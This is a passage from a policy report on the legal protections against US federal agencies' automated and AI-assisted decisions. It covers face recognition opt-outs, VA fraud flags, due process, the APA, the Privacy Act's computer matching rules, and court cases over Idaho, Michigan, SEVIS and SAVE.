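In September 2023, the department's Directive 026-11 gave US citizens a right to opt out of specific uses of face recognition outside law enforcement. It also provided that face recognition should not be the only basis for civil enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with letting an agent treat a Mobile Fortify match as conclusive.

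According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes from website directive on face recognition and face capture technologies*, the department removed the directive from its website soon after 14 February 2025. The removal did not repeal the directive, and its status is unclear. EPIC's *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA’s Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025) reported that the oversight board's staff wanted the department to state whether the directive still applied. The staff also found that the department's Chief Privacy Officer had not done the review of TSA's programme that the directive required.

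In September 2025, ICE awarded the face recognition company Clearview AI a follow-on contract with a reported total value of $9.2 million, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy*.

If the directive no longer applies, the checkpoint opt-out depends mainly on TSA policy, which the agency could change. The oversight board's staff recommended that the programme stay voluntary. But The Record reported that a summary from Senator Jeff Merkley's office described TSA as planning to "eventually make it mandatory".

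Merkley is a sponsor of the Traveler Privacy Protection Act, a bipartisan bill from May 2025. Fight for the Future's campaign page *STOP THE SPREAD OF FACIAL RECOGNITION AT AIRPORTS* says the bill would protect the right to opt out. The ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which Merkley and other Democrats introduced in February 2026, would ban immigration officers from acquiring or using face recognition. A ban makes more sense than an opt-out for street scans, since few people would feel free to refuse an agent who has just stopped them. By late August 2026, Congress had not paused TSA's programme, according to The BL:UF.

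### Arguments for and against a human alternative

The best reason for an opt-out is that a system can work well for most people but badly for a few, who may know why before the agency does. A transgender traveller may look different from their licence photo, and a veteran with a remote psychologist knows that the psychologist's address is far from their own. Opting out lets them avoid a likely error without first proving that the system is faulty.

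The BL:UF reports that TSA's own tests found a gap in match rates for Black travellers. Other figures suggest that such gaps can be small. Buolamwini and colleagues quote a passage from the oversight board's report in which West Africans had the highest rate of failed matches of any group, at 0.21%, about 9% above the average. At that rate, the system would fail to recognise about one West African traveller in 500. Most would therefore gain little from opting out, but the few whom it repeatedly fails to match could gain a lot.

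An opt-out helps only people who know they might need it. The veteran had no reason to avoid the fraud system until it flagged the claim, and many of the surveyed travellers did not know they could refuse a scan. An agency that relied on opt-outs to deal with a biased system would mainly protect its best-informed users, so it would still need to test and fix the system.

#### When the human process is worse

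OMB's fairness waiver allowed for the possibility that staff were more biased than the AI. Evidence from courts supports this concern, since judges can decide similar cases very differently. A human process may also be slower, which could leave someone who needs a benefit to pay the rent worse off.

One reply is that people can weigh this for themselves if the agency tells them how long each process takes and how often it makes mistakes. A waiver removes that choice even for someone the AI serves unusually badly. But if thousands of people choose the human queue because they dislike AI, people whose cases the software cannot handle will also wait longer. An agency in that position has a reasonable case for limiting the opt-out to people with a specific problem.

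#### The cost of two systems

The cost of keeping a human process alongside the AI depends on the task and on how many people opt out. At a TSA checkpoint, an officer is already there, so having them compare a face with a licence adds little cost.

Benefits work takes longer. VA's tool for memos on toxic exposure has helped with about 181,000 forms, and each memo can take 30 to 60 minutes by hand. As a rough estimate, if 5% of those veterans had opted out and each memo had taken 45 minutes, the extra work would have come to about 6,800 hours, less than four years of one employee's time. VA is large enough to handle that, although the estimate leaves out the cost of training and of running two procedures. If half the veterans had opted out, VA would have lost much of the tool's benefit.

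Agencies also need some staff who can do the work when the AI fails, as CBP's backup for failed matches shows. An opt-out increases the need for these staff and gives them regular practice in work they might otherwise forget how to do.

#### When people are afraid to choose

The option to refuse a face scan is of little use if refusing means an argument with an officer or a missed flight. In the survey, 49 respondents mentioned fear or discomfort about opting out, and 30 mentioned time pressure. Buolamwini and colleagues conclude that TSA should halt its use of face recognition while the public debates it. A halt would protect travellers who are afraid to refuse, but it would also take the scan away from those who prefer it.

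TSA could instead have officers check IDs by eye unless a traveller agreed to a photo, much as Touchless ID already requires people to sign up. The objection is that fewer people would use the cameras, which TSA says improve security and reduce queues. But in November 2024, twelve senators wrote that TSA had given Congress no evidence that it needed face recognition to shorten waits, catch fraudulent documents or stop terrorists from boarding. TSA could test the claim about queues by timing both kinds of check at the same airports, and publish the results.

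## Legal rights outside the memoranda

The veteran in Minnesota would almost certainly lose a lawsuit based only on the 2025 memorandum, even if VA ignored every clause on review and appeal. But VA must also obey the Constitution, acts of Congress and its own regulations, and people can enforce those. Most of this law predates modern AI and does not mention it. It usually governs the decision itself, so a person can often use it without proving, or even knowing, that an agency used AI.

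### When an agency ignores the memorandum

Vought left agencies largely responsible for noticing when a high-impact use lacks the minimum practices and has to stop. Each agency must document its safeguards and be ready to report them to OMB. A named official must also sign to accept the risk of each high-impact use, so OMB would know whom to ask about it.

In the 2023 consultation, one commenter doubted that OMB had the legal power to make agencies stop using an AI system. OMB replied that this power came from the two acts of Congress on AI and from its older authority over federal information policy. But Friedler and Selbst point out that OMB's single technical office could not realistically oversee thousands of AI uses, and that OMB may lack staff with deep expertise in AI. Since OMB has also declined to commit to setting penalties, an agency that does not report its own breach could keep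 running a system for a long time.

A member of the public who sues has to overcome the memorandum's disclaimer that it creates no rights for them. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) used the same wording in 2024. Both times, OMB put the disclaimer in a footnote about what should happen if a court blocks part of the memorandum, so it evidently expected that someone might sue.

Judges sometimes look beyond a disclaimer, and the Supreme Court has enforced some internal agency instructions but not others. In *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), it held the Bureau of Indian Affairs to a procedure in the bureau's manual because the rights of individuals were at stake. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a Social Security employee wrongly told a mother that she did not qualify for a benefit and, contrary to the agency's claims manual, did not advise her to apply in writing. She lost months of payments,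 and the Court held that the manual had no legal force. OMB's memorandum is closer to the manual in *Hansen* because it instructs agencies on how to run their own systems and expressly denies rights to anyone else.

The memorandum could still help indirectly. Suppose VA had predicted in its impact assessment that the system would flag veterans who see their psychologists by video, and had done nothing about it. The veteran's claim would have to rest on other law, but a judge could treat the assessment as evidence that VA had acted unreasonably.

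### Due process

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving a person of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". Property includes a benefit to which the person is legally entitled. In *Cushman v. Shinseki* (2009), a federal appeals court held that veterans' disability benefits are property in this sense. VA had denied Cushman's claim while the file contained an altered medical record, and the court found that the altered record had made the process unfair.

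How much process a person gets, and when, depends mainly on two Supreme Court cases. In the first, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City was cutting off people's welfare payments and offering a full hearing only afterwards. The Court required a hearing before the payments stopped, because someone entitled to welfare may have nothing to live on while waiting. The city had to give reasons in advance, let recipients present evidence and question witnesses, and let them bring a lawyer. The person deciding had to be impartial and could not have taken part in the decision under review.

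The Court required less process in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Social Security had sent George Eldridge its reasons and considered his written reply before ending his disability benefits. The Court held that the hearing could come after the benefits ended, and set out three factors for deciding what process is due. The table applies these factors to his case and to the veteran's.

| Factor | Eldridge's disability benefits | The veteran's suspended payment |
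|---|---|---|
| The person's interest | Serious, but the benefits did not depend on financial need and a successful appeal would bring back pay | Much the same, with rent due and a likely wait of about four months |
| The risk of error, and how much more procedure would reduce it | Fairly low in the Court's view, because the case turned on medical reports and Eldridge could reply before the benefits stopped | Higher, because the flag rests on distance and nobody asked the veteran to explain it |
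| The government's interest, including cost | Hearings for everyone would be expensive, and the agency might not recover payments made in the meantime | VA has to prevent fraud, but a letter and a short wait cost little |

The veteran's best argument is that VA could have reduced the risk of error by asking for an explanation before it suspended the payment, because the appointment records would have resolved the question. A court would be less likely to require a full hearing before the suspension, because *Mathews* found written procedures sufficient for a similar benefit.

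The strength of the argument depends on how often the flags are wrong. Suppose VA waits 60 days before suspending anyone's payments, and every honest veteran resolves the flag in that time. Each honest veteran then avoids losing about four monthly payments, while each dishonest claimant receives two more than they should. The two totals would be equal if a third of the flags were wrong. This arithmetic shows why a court would want to see VA's test results, although judges do not decide cases with it, and a missed rent payment may do more harm than an overpayment that VA can try to recover. The 2025 memorandum requires such testing for high-impact AI, so an agency that complies could produce evidence for a constitutional claim.

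Due process would probably entitle the veteran to know that the psychologist's address was the problem. It is much less likely to require VA to disclose that an AI system noticed the address, because the veteran can respond without knowing that. The use of AI would matter more if VA gave only a risk score as its reason, because the veteran could not respond to the score without learning what went into it.

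#### VA's own regulation

The veteran may not need to rely on the Constitution, because a VA regulation, 38 C.F.R. § 3.103, generally bars VA from ending, reducing or "otherwise adversely" affecting a compensation award until it has notified the person and allowed 60 days to submit evidence. The regulation has exceptions, such as when a beneficiary has given VA clear information that settles the matter, but none obviously covers a suspicion based on distance.

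In the running example, VA stopped the payment before sending written notice, which probably broke this rule unless an exception applied. The rule binds VA in a way that OMB's memorandum does not, because VA adopted it as a formal regulation. VA might argue that a suspension is only a temporary step, but the regulation covers adverse effects short of termination.

A statute also requires VA's decision notices to summarise the evidence VA considered and explain how to get access to it. If the employee treated the AI flag as evidence, the summary should arguably mention it, but an employee who recorded only the Texas address could leave the flag out.

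### Two state systems that failed in court

Courts have applied due process to automated decisions by state agencies. The Constitution holds federal agencies to much the same standard of fair procedure, although these rulings do not concern OMB's memoranda and some of the remedies differ.

#### Idaho's care budgets

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities sued Idaho over a formula that set their Medicaid budgets for home care. The class included about 4,000 people. Some budgets had fallen sharply, and the state's letters did not explain why. Idaho at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret.

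In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that protected the class while the case continued, agreeing that the notices were probably inadequate. The following year, the trial judge ruled that the formula itself arbitrarily deprived people of benefits and violated due process. The state had discarded about two-thirds of the records it had gathered to build the formula, because of errors and gaps, and had not shown that the rest were a reliable basis for it. Idaho later agreed in a settlement to develop a new method.

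Due process usually governs how an agency reaches and explains a decision, but in this case it applied to the tool itself. If a formula is wrong for a large share of people, a fair hearing for the few who appeal does not cure the problem. The plaintiffs needed the formula and its data to show how widespread the errors were, and they obtained them only through the lawsuit.

#### Michigan's fraud findings

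In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, a system that compared claimants' records with information from employers and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the claimant no longer used. If the claimant did not answer within about ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud without an employee looking at the case. The state demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and seized wages and tax refunds to collect the money.

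The state later reviewed its fraud findings from 2013 to 2015:

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

These percentages imply roughly 44,000 wrong findings. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure exactly how much the employees helped. But nearly half the findings were wrong even when an employee was involved, which suggests that an employee's participation does not make a system safe.

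In 2019 a federal appeals court let a due process claim proceed against officials involved with the system. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could seek money from the state if it violated their due process rights under the state constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year, about seven years after it stopped making fraud findings by computer alone.

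Idaho's system was a formula in a spreadsheet and Michigan's relied heavily on coded rules, so neither would clearly count as AI under OMB's definition, but that made no difference in court. However, someone harmed by a federal agency would find it harder to get damages. A civil rights statute allows people to seek damages from state officials who violate the federal Constitution, but it does not cover federal officials, and the Supreme Court allows very few similar claims against them. The veteran could expect to receive the missed months of compensation, but probably nothing for an eviction.

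### The Administrative Procedure Act

Two default rules in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 apply to individual decisions by federal agencies. An agency that denies a written application or request must give prompt notice and a brief statement of its grounds, unless the denial is self-explanatory. A court must set aside an agency's final action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In practice, the agency must have considered the relevant facts and explained how they led to its decision.

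Neither rule requires an agency to disclose that it used AI. "We could not verify your employment" may be a sufficient statement of grounds, even if the reason is that software failed to read the employer's letter. The duty to give grounds also applies more clearly to a refused application than to a suspension that the agency initiates.

Review for arbitrary action can examine the AI's role more directly, because judges assess a decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time. If an official's only reason is that a model produced a high score, the agency must defend the score, and it will struggle if nobody can explain what the score was based on. If the official has written a reason that stands without the AI, the agency can defend that reason instead. Kupor recommends this kind of documented, independent review in hiring. It should improve decisions, but it also makes them easier to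 defend, even when the official in fact relied on the model.

The material an agency gives the court should include what its officials considered, directly or indirectly, so a flag or an AI summary belongs there. But an agency might leave these out, and a person who has never heard of the system will not know to object.

The veteran could not simply take an APA claim to an ordinary federal court, because disputes about veterans' benefits must go through VA's appeal system to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which applies a similar test of arbitrariness. Social Security and Medicare also have their own appeal routes. The APA is therefore most useful to people whose disputes have no special appeal system, including many people with immigration disputes.

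#### The student record cases

Thousands of foreign students were in that position in the spring of 2025. According to Reason, Judge Jeffrey White found that ICE had checked about 1.3 million student visa holders against a national crime database. ICE sent the matching names to the State Department, which took about fifteen minutes to decide that all of those students' records should be terminated in SEVIS, ICE's database of foreign students.

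ICE terminated about 5,500 records in roughly four months, compared with about six in all of 2024. If officials handled all of them in the fifteen minutes, they spent about a sixth of a second on each. At a hearing in *Patel v. Lyons* (2025), the judge described one email listing the people and another with the instruction to "get rid of them all".

The crime database includes people who have been arrested but not convicted. The American Institute of Physics' *Details on the 'Student Criminal Alien Initiative'* (2026) notes that Patel had only a speeding ticket, which he had disclosed in his visa application. It finds no clear evidence that a case-by-case review had spared anyone.

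Mansi Reddy Bushireddy, a computer science graduate from India, had faced a shoplifting charge that a court dismissed in 2023, and the database entry recorded the dismissal. Her university told her that her record had been terminated because of a "criminal records check", without identifying the criminal record. ICE had given her no warning or opportunity to reply. In *Bushireddy v. Lyons*, the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the termination was arbitrary and capricious.

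WBHM's *Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students* reported that the government's defence rested partly on the argument that ending a SEVIS record did not by itself end a student's legal status. The government's public guidance appeared to contradict this. An ICE official described the terminations as a "red flag" that would prompt universities to check on their students. Judge Ana Reyes answered that ICE could simply have written to the universities.

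ICE found these students by having a computer compare names, and officials adopted the results in bulk. Nothing in the rulings suggests that the search used AI. A plain database search probably falls outside OMB's definition of AI, so OMB's memoranda would not have helped the students. The courts asked what legal ground ICE had for ending each record, and ICE had no good answer. The courts did not need to decide whether an automated search is a good way to find people.

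Those who sued under the APA got relief quickly. Bushireddy filed her case on 11 April 2025, a week after the termination, and ten days later the judge ordered ICE to restore the record. In May, JURIST's *US federal judge blocks Trump administration from terminating international student visas* (2025) reported that White had issued an injunction protecting students nationwide. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal* reported that scores of lawsuits had led the department to restore the records.

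Restoring Bushireddy's record did not reverse the State Department's revocation of her visa, and ICE could not delete the termination from the record's history. ICE also issued a new policy on terminations and argued that it was a reason to end the lawsuit. The judge was unconvinced, partly because the policy included a disclaimer that students could not rely on it in court. Judges may give little weight to safeguards that an agency gives people no right to enforce.

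### The Privacy Act

The Privacy Act of 1974 lets people see the records that an agency retrieves under their names and ask the agency to correct them. The agency must acknowledge a correction request within ten working days, then make the change or explain its refusal. If it refuses, the person can ask for an internal review and then go to court. Agencies must also keep records accurate and complete enough to be fair to the people they make decisions about.

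The veteran could ask VA for the claims file, the flag and any report the AI system produced, if VA stores them under the veteran's name. An agency can exempt investigative files from access. But if it has denied someone a benefit because of such a file, it must generally hand over the material, except where that would expose a confidential source. The veteran might learn about the AI system from a records request, though the request could take months.

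Correction is less useful. Courts usually let people correct facts in a file but not an agency's judgements, and "possible fraud" is a judgement. If the system had used an old address, the veteran could have VA fix it. But the psychologist's address is accurate, and VA drew the wrong conclusion from it. A person can recover damages for an inaccurate record only by showing that the agency acted intentionally or wilfully and caused a financial loss.

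The Privacy Act covers the records an AI system uses and the records it produces, whatever kind of software is involved, but it does not give people a right to see or challenge the model.

The Privacy Act protects only US citizens and lawful permanent residents. In a court filing about another foreign student, Rümeysa Öztürk, the U.S. government (2025) argued that the Act therefore barred her from seeking a change to a SEVIS record. Under that argument, a statute that gives some people an extra right would take away everyone else's ordinary claim under the APA. The judge in Bushireddy's case rejected the argument, as other courts had.

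#### Computer matching

Congress added rules on computer matching to the Privacy Act in 1988. They are the closest thing in federal statute to the individual notice and human review that OMB required in 2024. They apply when an agency compares its computerised records with those of another agency, or with certain records from outside the federal government, to check who is eligible for a federal benefit or to recover overpayments. The agencies need a written agreement and the approval of an internal board. Before an agency cuts someone's benefit because of a match, it must normally do the following:

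1. It independently verifies the information. If the match suggests undeclared income, for example, the agency must confirm the amount, the period, and whether the person really had access to the money.
2. It sends the person a notice that states what it found and explains how to contest it.
3. It waits for the person to respond, for 30 days unless the benefit programme sets a different period.

The board can excuse verification for some simple information it considers highly reliable, and an agency can act sooner to protect public health or safety. Otherwise the steps are mandatory, and no Chief AI Officer can waive them. They apply to any adverse action that results from the match, even if the match was not a principal basis for the decision.

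These rules come close to regulating automation itself, because they apply when a computer makes the comparison, whether or not it uses AI. They would have helped the veteran, because VA would have had to check the distance, explain it in a letter and wait for the appointment records before changing the payment.

The rules generally do not cover a benefit check that uses only one agency's own records, such as VA's comparison of two addresses already in its files. If VA had compared the veteran's claim with Social Security's earnings records, it would have had to follow all three steps. The distinction made some sense in 1988, when Congress was worried about agencies pooling their files, but it makes less sense now that one agency can draw damaging conclusions from its own data. Since 2016 the rules have also exempted matching by inspectors general, who do much of the government's anti-fraud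 work.

#### The citizenship database

The largest recent case about federal data matching concerns SAVE, a Department of Homeland Security system for verifying immigration status and citizenship. In 2025 the Trump administration expanded it with data on US citizens, including Social Security numbers, and states used it to look for non-citizens on their voter rolls. The League of Women Voters and the privacy group EPIC sued.

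On 22 June 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, who also decided Bushireddy's case, ruled for the plaintiffs in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026). NPR's *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful* (2026) reported that she found the agencies had no statutory authority for the overhaul and had violated the Privacy Act, the Social Security Act and the APA. She set aside the department's October 2025 notice describing the expanded system. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Voter Info Centralization Blocked as Privacy Breach* (2026), she also ordered several agencies to stop centralising citizens' data.

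The Washington Times (2026) reported evidence in the case that a quarter of the voters flagged by the matching in Travis County, Texas, had already proved their citizenship. Some eligible voters lost their registration because SAVE flagged them by mistake and they did not answer follow-up letters. Campaign Legal Center's *LWV v. DHS Summary Judgment Opinion* (2026) added that the agencies had known that some of the citizenship data was unreliable. Michigan's system had also treated a failure to reply as an answer, and giving people time to reply to a letter does not protect those who never open it.

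The Privacy Act lets a person obtain court orders mainly to get access to records or have them corrected. In its brief, the League of Women Voters (2026) argued that the APA provides a remedy for other violations of the Privacy Act, and that the department had broken the rules on computer matching. If courts keep accepting the first argument, groups could use the APA to stop an unlawful matching system for everyone, without waiting for each person it harms to sue.

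The ruling may not be final. The government defended SAVE as a lawful way to verify citizenship. In *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026), filed in September, it asked the Supreme Court to suspend the order.

Even well-informed plaintiffs can struggle to find out which system they are challenging. The immigrants' rights group CHIRLA sued the same month over a federal claim about 190,832 people on California's voter rolls, without knowing whether the government had reached that number using SAVE or other data (CHIRLA, 2026). An organisation with lawyers can sue to find out, but a voter who receives an unexplained query might not realise that a database was involved.

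### The statutes behind the memoranda, and bills to extend them

Congress has legislated on federal AI mostly to direct how OMB and the agencies organise themselves. Under the AI in Government Act of 2020, OMB's guidance must address civil rights, civil liberties, discrimination and unintended consequences, and OMB must update it periodically. Every two years until 2036, agencies must publish plans for following the guidance. Friedler and Selbst note that this act prevented the Trump administration from dropping civil rights from its memorandum entirely.

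The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires agencies to keep public inventories of their AI uses. The requirement lasts five years and expires in early 2028 unless Congress renews it. The inventories could continue after that because OMB also bases them on Executive Order 13960 and the 2025 memorandum, but a president could then end them without Congress.

Neither act entitles a person to notice of a decision, human review or an appeal. OMB could therefore remove individual notice in 2025 without violating either act.

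Apart from the face recognition bills, two proposals from the last Congress would have changed this:

| Bill | What it would have given people | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent Automated Governance Act (Senate, 2023) | Notice when an agency used an automated system to make or substantially influence a critical decision, and a chance for human review independent of that system | Approved in committee; lapsed in January 2025 |
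| Federal AI Governance and Transparency Act (House, 2024) | A process for notifying people whom an agency decision influenced by AI had substantially affected | Approved in committee; lapsed in January 2025 |

Both bills had bipartisan sponsors, but neither reached a vote of the full chamber. Any similar bill in the current Congress will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it passes in the next few weeks.

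The Senate bill had the better trigger, because "substantially influence" would have covered a fraud flag that an employee adopted, and "automated system" would have covered tools that OMB does not count as AI. But the bill still relied on OMB guidance, so a later OMB could have weakened the details, though it could not have dropped notice altogether. People might also have had trouble enforcing those details in court.

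Congress could instead extend the matching rules, which agencies have followed since the 1980s, to scores and flags that an agency produces from its own records. VA would then have to verify a flag, explain it and wait before suspending a payment. Checking every flag would take staff time, and some dishonest claimants would collect another month or two of benefits. Agencies already accept both drawbacks when the suspicion comes from a match with another agency's records.
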